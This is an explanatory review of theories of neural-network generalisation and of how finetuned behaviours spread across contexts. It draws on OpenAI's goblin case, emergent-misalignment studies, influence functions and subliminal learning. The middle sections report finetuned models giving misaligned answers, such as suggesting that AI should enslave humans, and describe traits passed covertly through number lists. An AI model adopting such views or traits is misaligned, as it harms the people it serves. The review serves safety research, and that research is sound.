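# Theories of generalisation in neural networks and how finetuned behaviours spread across contexts

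## What it means for a finetuned behaviour to spread

Finetuning trains an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Companies use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant and to teach that assistant particular jobs or manners. The training always happens in some context, which means everything in the input besides the user's request that may affect behaviour, such as a topic, a format or an instruction to be playful. Sometimes the trained behaviour also appears when people use the model in other contexts, in which case it has spread. Language models are neural networks, which are systems of adjustable numbers called weights, so theories of how neural networks generalise bear on whether a behaviour will spread.

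*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an odd example from ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT at the time, and one of these, "Nerdy", added an instruction before the conversation that described a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". When use of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions. "Goblin" mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

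OpenAI traced the Nerdy share of the mentions to a reward used in training. This automatic score was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, it was higher for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for outputs for the same problem without them. The remaining third of the mentions is harder to explain, because OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. Over the course of training, however, the rate of mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as the rate with it, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred.

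It probably had, but the case is not a clean test. OpenAI reuses text that its models produce as training examples for later training. Once the reward has made goblins common in that text, some of it enters the next round of examples, and the next model then learns goblins from direct demonstration. If those examples come without the Nerdy prompt, a goblin in an ordinary conversation is simply a trained behaviour in its training context, and nothing needs to have spread. OpenAI did find many goblin and gremlin examples in the finetuning data of GPT-5.5, a model that never launched with the Nerdy personality and still used the words more than GPT-5.4. The curves from within training are better evidence than the rise from one release to the next. Even so, OpenAI reports no run with the loop cut, and the loop may already have touched the model from which those curves start. (A laboratory version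 without the loop exists: Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models to mention goblins under one fixed prompt and watched for them under others.)

### How training gives a model its behaviour

A developer begins with pretraining, which adjusts a network's weights so that it gives high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Because novelists, forum users, lawyers and many others wrote that text, the resulting model can continue a passage in many voices but does not yet have a settled manner of its own.

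Supervised finetuning uses pairs of a request and a written response, and each training step raises the probability of that response given that request. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a grader scores each one, and the training step makes high-scoring responses more likely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, point out that a set of written responses carries a great deal of detail, including traces of whatever instruction produced them, whereas a score is a single number. So if a behaviour spreads after reinforcement learning, the experimenter cannot attribute the spread to hidden traces in text that the model didn't write.

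Many of the experiments on spread do not change all the weights. They use a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter trains about 262,000 numbers, roughly 1.6% of the 16.8 million that full finetuning would train. The correction can still affect every input, because the adapter is applied to all of them and its construction doesn't limit it to the context in which it was trained.

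A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before the user's first message, such as the Nerdy instruction. A persona is a consistent pattern of traits that a model shows, whether it comes from a prompt or from training. If no prompt assigns a persona, a finished chat model shows its default one, usually a helpful assistant.

### Doing well on more of the same, and choosing among policies

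"Generalisation" refers to two problems that are easy to confuse. The older one is to explain why a large network does well on new examples of the kind it trained on. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed why this is puzzling. They trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 86% to 89% on new ones, depending on settings. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the same network and training procedure again reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.8% on new ones, about what guessing would give.

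When a network is trained on random labels, the gap between its training and test accuracy is 90 points, compared with 11 to 14 points for true labels. This is a problem for classical theory, which bounds the gap by measuring how flexible the class of possible models is, without considering whether the labels make sense. The same bound must cover both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points, which is too high to be useful. The network could have memorised the true labels too, so explaining why it learned something useful about aeroplanes and frogs requires looking at the training and data rather than the network's size.

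Three phenomena come up constantly in the literature that followed. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. In grokking, a model reaches perfect training accuracy early but good test accuracy only much later. All three are somewhat less exotic than their reputation suggests. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a plain linear model and dates its discovery to about three decades before deep learning made it famous. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that, outside grokking's original setting, experimenters have to induce it by greatly increasing the starting weights.

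All of this work assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. The goblin case breaks that assumption, because conversations without the Nerdy prompt come from a different source than conversations with it. Here, several policies (rules for responding to inputs) fit the finetuning data equally well, and the question is which one the model learns.

Take two contexts, N for a nerdy system prompt and D for no system prompt. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on 1,000 requests, all under N, and every response mentions a goblin. Training minimises the average of

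−log p(response | N, request)

over those examples. D appears nowhere in the expression. Let the trained model mention goblins with probability 1 under N and with probability *q* under D. Then *q* = 0, *q* = 1 and everything between them give exactly the same training loss. Fresh test requests under N do not help either, because every value of *q* passes that test as well. "Always mention a goblin" and "mention a goblin when the prompt is nerdy" are equally good policies as far as the data can show.

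The developer could add examples under D in which no goblin appears. That would rule out the first policy, but "mention a goblin when the prompt is nerdy" and "mention a goblin when the prompt asks for playfulness" would still fit the data equally well, even though they differ on a system prompt for a comedian. However many examples the developer adds, the remaining policies will differ in some other context. In practice, *q* is settled by the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to find some solutions before others that fit the training data equally well.

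*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a network that fits its data perfectly as a textbook case of underdetermination, in which many models agree on the training set and disagree elsewhere. For linear models with at least as many weights as examples, the standard training method provably picks the fitting solution whose weights are smallest overall. No comparable theorem exists for language models, but *q* cannot be set freely, because the same weights compute the answers under N and under D. A training step that makes goblins likelier under one prompt will generally change their probability under the other, though by how much is an open question.

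### Measuring the spread

Zhao and colleagues give the quantity that the rest of this subject needs. Write B(s; t) for the rate of a behaviour when a model finetuned under context t faces test requests under context s. The narrowness of the training context t is then

Δ(t) = B(t; t) − average of B(s; t) over the other contexts s

The average excludes contexts where the behaviour is explicitly requested, because a requested goblin is not evidence of spread. In the two-context example, Δ is 1 − *q*.

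Zhao and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on responses that mentioned goblins, using the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The model then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under the other prompts. Narrowness, the difference between these rates, was 16.6 percentage points, so most of the behaviour had spread to the other prompts. When they trained the same behaviour under other system prompts, the corresponding rates were 63.8% and 0.4%, giving a narrowness of 63.4 points, so the behaviour had hardly spread.

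A narrowness of zero can mean either that the model never learned the behaviour or that it learned the behaviour and shows it everywhere, so experimenters have to report both rates along with the difference. The average can also hide one context where the behaviour is very common if it is absent from many others, and it depends on which contexts the experimenter included.

The gap in percentage points can point the opposite way from OpenAI's relative measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that goblin mentions triple under Nerdy from 3% to 9% and triple elsewhere from 0.1% to 0.3%. In relative terms, the behaviour has spread completely. In percentage points, the gap has widened from 2.9 to 8.7, so the behaviour looks narrower. OpenAI's finding of a nearly equal relative rise is therefore compatible with goblin mentions having stayed heavily concentrated under Nerdy in absolute terms, as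 the 66.7% figure suggests.

### The original emergent misalignment experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues made the spread of finetuned behaviour a safety concern with *Emergent Misalignment*, which they posted in February 2025, with a journal version following in *Nature* in January 2026. They finetuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for help with some Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the journal version, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it had been trained to do. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts,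 for example, the finetuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

Betley and colleagues coined the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The trained behaviour was bad code and the behaviour that surfaced elsewhere was bad opinions, so subtracting 20 from 80 doesn't measure narrowness. Measuring narrowness requires scoring one behaviour the same way in every context.

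*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls for the insecure dataset. The "secure" dataset kept the user requests but replaced the responses with sound code, to test whether finetuning on code is enough to cause broad misalignment. The "educational-insecure" dataset kept the insecure responses word for word but changed the requests to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment. Since the educational-insecure responses were identical to the insecure ones, whatever spread from the insecure dataset depended on the relation between the request and the response, and the rival accounts of emergent misalignment have to explain that.

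The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The 6% figure is the fairer measure of the effect's size, and it is still high for a model that started near zero.

Later replications agree on large models but are less consistent on smaller ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the insecure and secure finetuning on four models, using the eight selected questions and a GPT-4o judge that scored alignment from 0 to 100. The study changed all the weights of the two GPT models and used rank-32 adapters for the two Qwen models.

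| Model | Before finetuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Finetuning on harmless code alone, the control in the middle column, lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points, about a third of the total fall. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore count only the difference between insecure and secure finetuning. By that standard they reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, with a rise of 13.4 percentage points on their own 240-prompt test. Of twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3 (235 billion) showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one.

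Other results on how readily misalignment spreads are mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dickson on open models in which misalignment stayed well under 1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the experimenters traced most of this recovery to a difference in response length. When response lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

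Insecure code appears to be a rather weak trigger for misalignment. Wang and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and every set produced more misalignment than the code did. They also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, where the model never saw a written bad answer. Schreiber and Goldstein found that reckless medical advice misaligned all twelve of the models they trained on it. This result is less surprising because advice that endangers patients is closely related to test questions about harm and safety, so the behaviour didn't have to spread as far.

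Later work found that models finetuned on the educational control data can still give misaligned answers in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on the same educational-insecure data in seven separate runs and, like Betley and colleagues, found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added text to those questions that resembled the training requests, with a line about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate, the misalignment rate rose to 7.1%. Models finetuned on secure code stayed near zero with the same added text, so the text alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, gave misaligned answers to the modified questions only 0.3% of the time.

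## Gradient overlap: how training on one prompt changes answers to another

A training step under one system prompt also affects answers under the others, because they all depend on the same weights. Calculus gives the size of this effect for one small step, and a family of theories about how finetuned behaviours spread starts from that calculation.

### One training step

The model's score for some behaviour on input S is z(S), where S includes both the system prompt and the user's request. The score is in logits, or log-odds, so a behaviour with probability p scores log(p / (1 − p)). The gradient ∇z(S) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the score changes as that weight changes.

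A training step on S moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, −log p. The slope of that loss with respect to the score is −(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

change in weights = η (1 − p) ∇z(S)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Now take a different input Q, perhaps the same request with no system prompt. To find how far its score moves, multiply the change in each weight by the sensitivity of Q's score to that weight, and add up the results:

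change in z(Q) ≈ η (1 − p) K(Q, S), where K(Q, S) = ∇z(Q) · ∇z(S)

K is the tangent kernel. K(Q, S) is large when the weight changes that raise the score on S also raise it on Q. If it is zero, the training step doesn't change the score on Q, and if it is negative, training on S makes the behaviour less common on Q. The change on S itself is proportional to K(S, S), so the ratio K(Q, S) / K(S, S), called the relative overlap, is the share of that change that carries over to Q.

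Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers under every prompt, which is a score of −4.6 logits. Finetuning under the Nerdy prompt adds 4 logits to the score under that prompt, raising the rate to 36%. A persona with a relative overlap of 0.8 gains 3.2 logits and reaches about 20%. One with an overlap of 0.1 gains 0.4 logits and reaches about 1.5%, which an experimenter could easily mistake for no change. The table extends the example to longer training and assumes that the overlap stays constant.

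| Relative overlap with the training context | Rate after training adds 4 logits | Rate after training adds 8 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the training context itself) | 36% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 2.2% |

Even when the overlap is constant, the narrowness of the behaviour can change during training. At an overlap of 0.8, the gap between the training context and the other persona shrinks from 16 points to 11 as training continues, while at 0.5 it grows from 29 points to 61. The other persona's final rate also depends on its starting rate. A solemn persona that mentions goblins in 0.01% of its answers would reach 0.5% after gaining the full 4 logits, so a low rate after training does not by itself show that little carried over.

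The kernel is also symmetric, meaning K(Q, S) equals K(S, Q), so if training under a helpful-assistant prompt moves a pirate persona, training under the pirate persona should move the helpful assistant. Zhao and colleagues found an apparent asymmetry, in which goblins learned under the assistant prompt spread widely but goblins learned under other prompts hardly spread at all. Relative overlap can be asymmetric because it divides by K(S, S), which makes a prompt that produces large gradients look narrower as a training context. This explanation would require evidence that gradients under the other prompts are much larger.

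*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning. The change in each next-token probability is a sum over the model's own responses, each weighted by its reward and by a kernel between the two contexts. The first part of the kernel depends only on how similar the model's final internal vectors are in the two contexts, and the second depends on how the weights beneath produce those vectors. The vectors are fairly similar even across unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. As long as the similarity is positive, the first part of the kernel pushes up the rewarded token more than any other, whatever the context.

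Tomihari uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. By the same reasoning, rewarding "goblin" under one prompt has some tendency to make the word more likely under all prompts. Whatever confines it to the Nerdy prompt has to come from the other part of the kernel.

### Many steps, with a kernel that changes

Finetuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and K depends on the weights, which every step changes. Arthur Jacot and colleagues found in 2018 that the problem disappears for an idealised network of infinite width, whose kernel stays fixed throughout training. With a squared-error loss, the outcome of training to a perfect fit is then a piece of linear algebra:

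change on Q = K(Q, S) K(S, S)⁻¹ × change on S

S now stands for the whole training set, so K(S, S) is a table of overlaps between every pair of training examples.

This version can handle training examples that push the goblin score in different directions. Suppose every pair among the nerdy prompt, a comedian prompt and no prompt has an overlap of 0.8. If the developer trains only under the nerdy prompt and adds 4 logits there, the comedian gains 3.2 logits and reaches 20%, as before. If the developer also includes examples with no prompt that hold the score where it started, the comedian gains only 1.8 logits and reaches about 6%. These counterexamples remove most of the increase that comes from features the nerdy and comedian prompts share with everything else. The comedian's rate still rises because the data contain no examples that distinguish the comedian from the nerd.

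Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. The fixed-kernel approximation may be more accurate for finetuning than for training from scratch, since finetuning starts from a capable model and usually changes it only slightly. Tomihari cites a 2023 study by Malladi and colleagues in which finetuning on tasks phrased as prompts behaved much as a kernel would predict. This suggests that the approximation can work for small changes in behaviour, but it is less clear that it holds when finetuning gives the model a noticeably different character.

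### Litman and Guo's theory

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) let the kernel change and add up its effects along the path training took. They divide the possible changes in the training outputs into a signal channel, where training reduced the loss, and a reservoir, where it did not.

Suppose two training requests have identical gradients, but one is labelled "goblin" and the other "no goblin". Changing the weights can raise both scores or lower both, but it can't raise one and lower the other. The shared movement belongs to the signal channel, and the disagreement between the labels belongs to the reservoir. Because the disagreement never changes the weights, it can't affect the answer to any other input. Litman and Guo prove this in general. The kernel between test and training inputs is J_Q J_Sᵀ, where J_Q and J_S collect the gradients of the test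 and training inputs, so any direction that J_Sᵀ sends to zero during training has no effect on the test outputs.

Some noise does get into the signal channel, and there the theory relies on how networks are trained in practice. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient is an average pull plus a random fluctuation. A pull present across the whole dataset accumulates in proportion to training time T, and Litman and Guo call this accumulation drift. The fluctuations partly cancel, so their accumulation, called diffusion, grows only as √(ηT/b), where b is the batch size. Label noise also leaves a small average pull, but this shrinks as 1/√n with the number of examples n, provided that swapping a couple of examples barely changes the gradients.

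The theory's main result for spread is train-test coupling. Under squared loss, the change on any fixed set of test inputs is an exact linear function of the change on the training inputs, however much the kernel moves:

change on test inputs = A × change on training inputs

In one experiment, the kernel's drift from its starting value peaked at 4.8 times the size of that value and settled at 2.4 times, far outside the fixed-kernel regime. The changes calculated with A still correlated at 0.991 with the observed changes on test inputs, with a relative error of 0.165.

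This result is impressive, but nobody could use it before training to predict which personas a behaviour will reach, because Litman and Guo compute A from kernels recorded throughout the finished run, including the kernels between the training and test inputs. The exact result also requires squared loss and training in infinitely small steps. Language models train on log loss, for which the theory allows a remainder that the training outputs do not determine.

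As for the three older puzzles, the theory explains them mostly in the fixed-kernel case, where one formula separates what a network has yet to learn from the noise it has absorbed:

- **Double descent.** Letting the network use one more independent direction lowers test error if that direction carries more signal than noise and raises it otherwise. Test error goes up and down as the balance changes.
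- **Benign overfitting.** The weight changes that fit the noise have little effect on test inputs. Litman and Guo describe such noise as sitting in the reservoir, which is a little loose, because a network with a fixed kernel never fits the error in its reservoir at all.
- **Grokking.** The directions that learn fastest happen to fit noise, and the slower ones that carry the real rule catch up much later. In one of their runs, the network fitted its training set after about 1,000 steps but stayed at chance on new examples until about 100,000.

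Litman and Guo also tested the distinction between drift and diffusion more directly by turning it into a training rule. The rule updates a weight only if the squared average of its gradient across a batch exceeds the variance of that gradient divided by b − 1. On a modular division task known for grokking, a small network trained this way reached 95% accuracy on new examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard optimiser. When they finetuned a small Qwen model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the two answers swapped in 30% of the pairs, the rule raised final accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%.

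The reservoir and coupling theorems hold for any test input, including one with an unfamiliar system prompt. But the results that predict lower error on new examples assume, as the older literature does, that training and test data come from the same source, so they don't cover a new persona. If every Nerdy answer in training mentions a goblin, that signal is consistent, so drift will carry it, and the theory correctly predicts goblins in answers to new Nerdy requests. Whether goblins also appear under a pirate prompt depends on the overlap between the two prompts, which the theory doesn't specify. Experimenters can measure this overlap, and the most informative designs would hold it fixed while varying the persona.

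### Tracing misalignment back to training examples

Influence functions apply the same dot product to a finished model. They estimate how some behaviour φ would change if one training example had counted slightly more:

influence of example m on φ = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(m)

Here ℓ(m) is the loss on the example and H measures how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives more importance to flat directions, where moving the weights has little effect on the loss on the rest of the data. Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves the dot product of two gradients, as in the tangent kernel.

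Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used these scores to ask which examples cause emergent misalignment. They finetuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A judge model then rated 45% of the finetuned model's answers to 44 varied questions as misaligned. They ranked the training examples by influence on those answers, removed a fifth of the data and retrained, using twelve combinations of starting seed and data order.

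| Examples removed before retraining | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

So the scores do help identify the data that causes misalignment, although removing the worst fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place. The differences were larger when the experimenters trained on small slices of the data. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by 20. This may be partly because the model learned the advice itself better from some slices than from others. Training on the least influential fifth reduced bad answers about careers from roughly 95% to just under 80%.

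A much simpler score worked nearly as well, which is the most useful detail for the overlap account. This score ignores curvature and takes the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is the tangent kernel's dot product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. But both scores come from a model that has already become misaligned, so they help explain spread only after it has happened. Paulo and colleagues found that scores based on half of the test questions worked about equally well when they judged the retrained models on all of the questions.

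Paulo and colleagues did not reach a convincing hypothesis about what makes an example influential. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, user vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate, and choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. Removing the fifth of examples that a commercial-style harm filter scored as most harmful made no significant difference.

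Rankings of the examples by influence also differ between models. Rankings from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. This would be expected if influence depends on a particular model's gradients as well as on the text. It also makes the rankings less useful, because a developer can't reuse them for the next model.

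In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) identify gradients' sensitivity to surface wording as another weakness. They asked a finetuned Qwen2.5-7B about getting revenge, and it recommended buying a weapon while also mentioning identity checks and free speech law. When they traced that answer with ordinary influence functions, the top-ranked themes in the training data included legal terms, tax relief and cooking. They then replaced the gradient of the answer with the gradient of a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks "evil", and the top themes became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

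The change also improved the filtering. Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, from misaligned opinions, medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths solutions. On all four, removing data by its influence on the trait direction controlled the "evil" score better than removing it by ordinary influence. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave a score roughly ten times as high. Another method needs less compute because it compares each example's activations with the trait direction instead of using gradients. It did well when the training topic was close to the test questions but became unreliable for the maths mistakes, which are furthest from "evil".

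These results make it harder to separate gradient overlap from explanations based on character. If the model has an "evil" direction, the gradients for training examples and a test question can overlap strongly because both involve that direction. The kernel describes how much training on one example changes the answer to another, but it does not explain why the model's weights connect bad career advice to questions about ruling the world.

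### Subliminal learning

In all of these datasets, a human reader can see what is wrong with the examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters give a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and finetune a "student", a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before, although the lists never mention them.

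Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen when the two models start from the same weights. Suppose one training step for the trait moves the teacher's weights by Δ. On some unrelated input, let J be the matrix of gradients of the outputs. The teacher's outputs there now differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a student trained to close that gap moves its own weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

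Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η |JΔ|²

Because a squared length is never negative, imitating the teacher on any input moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, leaves it where it was. Since Δ was a step that strengthened the trait, the student's step also strengthens it, to first order. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) express the same result as a product of two tangent kernels. Training for the trait changes the unrelated outputs through one kernel, and imitating those outputs changes the trait through its transpose. If the teacher and student start from different weights, the two kernels no longer match and the product can have either sign.

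The proof covers a single small step, so *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as a result that holds near the shared starting point but isn't guaranteed over a whole training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many steps. They used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to copy only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student was never trained on images of digits, yet it classified 55% of test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

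The overlap behind this was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between the gradient for copying the teacher and the gradient for recognising digits. The similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student copied the spare outputs just as well. This is a very direct test of the mechanism, and it shows that a small overlap can have a large effect if it points the same way for enough steps.

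The theorem fits language models less well. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student must share the teacher's starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found otherwise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that differ in starting weights, pretraining data order or both. They counted the students with a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, then measured how much that preference had increased.

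| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights therefore help a great deal in this experiment, but they are not necessary. When the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its written numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Part of the explanation may be that the numbers carry more information than they appear to. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched the teacher's only in how often they began with each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo-1B, a somewhat larger model. At least some of the transfer in these small models therefore comes from a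 simple statistical pattern that a different model can also learn.

Researchers also disagree about whether adapters cause the effect. Nief and colleagues found that it rises and then falls as the adapter's rank increases, and vanishes when they train all the weights, which is why their title calls it an artifact. But Tang and colleagues obtained it in Pythia-160M while training all the weights with plain gradient descent. Adapters therefore can't be the whole cause, though the two studies used very different models, and the effect may well be more robust in one than in the other.

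Nief and colleagues' most relevant finding for spread between personas is that a finetuned preference appeared far more often under the system prompt used in training than under a different one. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." With a rank-32 adapter, the finetuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, up from 8.9% before training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. When they trained a rank-8 adapter with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the rate was 97.9% under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default.

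The preference had spread from numbers to animals, which seem unrelated, but not from one bland assistant prompt to another. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to a single name, "Qwen". Most of the effect remained when they switched the adapter on only at that word, and very little remained when they switched it on everywhere else. This is consistent with gradient overlap, since the name appeared in every training example and again in the matching test, so its contributions would add up. But gradient overlap doesn't predict that the name would matter so much more than the rest of the prompt.

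## Simplicity and loss geometry: which of many fitting solutions training finds

Explanations based on gradient overlap describe how a model changes from one training step to the next. An older family of accounts considers all the weight settings that fit the training data, and explains generalisation by a tendency of training to find simple ones. In the earlier goblin example, "always mention a goblin" seems simpler than "mention a goblin when the prompt is nerdy" because it has no condition to check, so this tendency would make the habit spread to other prompts. That prediction depends on how one measures simplicity and on whether training does tend to find simple solutions.

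### Description length

One measure is the number of bits it takes to write a rule down. The minimum description length principle selects the rule that gives the shortest message in two parts:

message length = bits for the rule + bits for the data, given the rule

Both goblin rules predict the Nerdy examples equally well, so the second part is the same for both and the shorter rule is preferred. By convention, each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability, so a broad rule that is 10 bits shorter than the narrow one starts out 1,024 times as probable, and that ratio stays the same however many Nerdy examples there are.

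This measure has a weakness, which is that length depends on the language. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a rule, differs by at most a constant between programming languages. The constant hardly matters for large programs, but it could easily exceed the difference of a few bits between two goblin rules. The narrow rule might even be shorter in a language with a single word for whatever the nerdy mentor does.

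A neural network comes with a language of its own. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a code in which the length of a rule is

log (volume of the whole weight space / volume of the settings that nearly compute the rule)

Rules that many weight settings can compute therefore get short codes. The study also compared a volume-based estimate of complexity with a practical one in the open Pythia language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher volume-based estimates generally tolerated less compression, such as storing each weight with fewer bits.

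### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds turn a preference for simple rules into a guarantee about new examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* gives the simplest relative of these bounds, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

R(h) is the error of the trained rule h on new examples, and R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples. Δ is the range of the error measure, which is 1 if each answer counts as right or wrong. P(h) is the prior probability of the rule, fixed before seeing the data, so log 1/P(h) is a description length. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ at 5%, the error on new examples is at most 9.2% for a 20-bit rule and 10.9% for a 30-bit rule. A full PAC-Bayes bound covers a distribution Q of trained networks and replaces log 1/P(h) with KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from the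 prior.

Unlike the classical bounds that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed to be useless, these bounds can be informative for large networks. If the prior favours networks that compress to small files, one can train a network, compress it and put the file size into the formula. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites one such bound, which shows with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

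However, the bound does little to distinguish the two goblin rules, because both do well on new Nerdy requests. It applies to whichever rule training finds and does not predict which one that will be. It is valid even if the prior is unrelated to the rules the learner actually tends to find, although it is then looser. To predict spread, we also need the claim that gradient descent itself tends to find rules with a high P(h).

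### Volume and flatness

The usual argument for that claim is the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines it as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions of weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces.

A toy network illustrates why choosing weights at random would favour simple rules. Suppose it has ten weights, each either +1 or −1, which gives 1,024 possible settings. If the broad goblin rule requires particular values for four weights and leaves six free, 64 settings compute it. If the narrow rule requires three more weights to recognise the prompt, only 8 settings do. Someone who drew settings at random until one fitted the Nerdy data would find the broad rule eight times as often as the narrow one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko,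 2026) cites work reporting that in real networks, too, the probability that random weights compute a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity.

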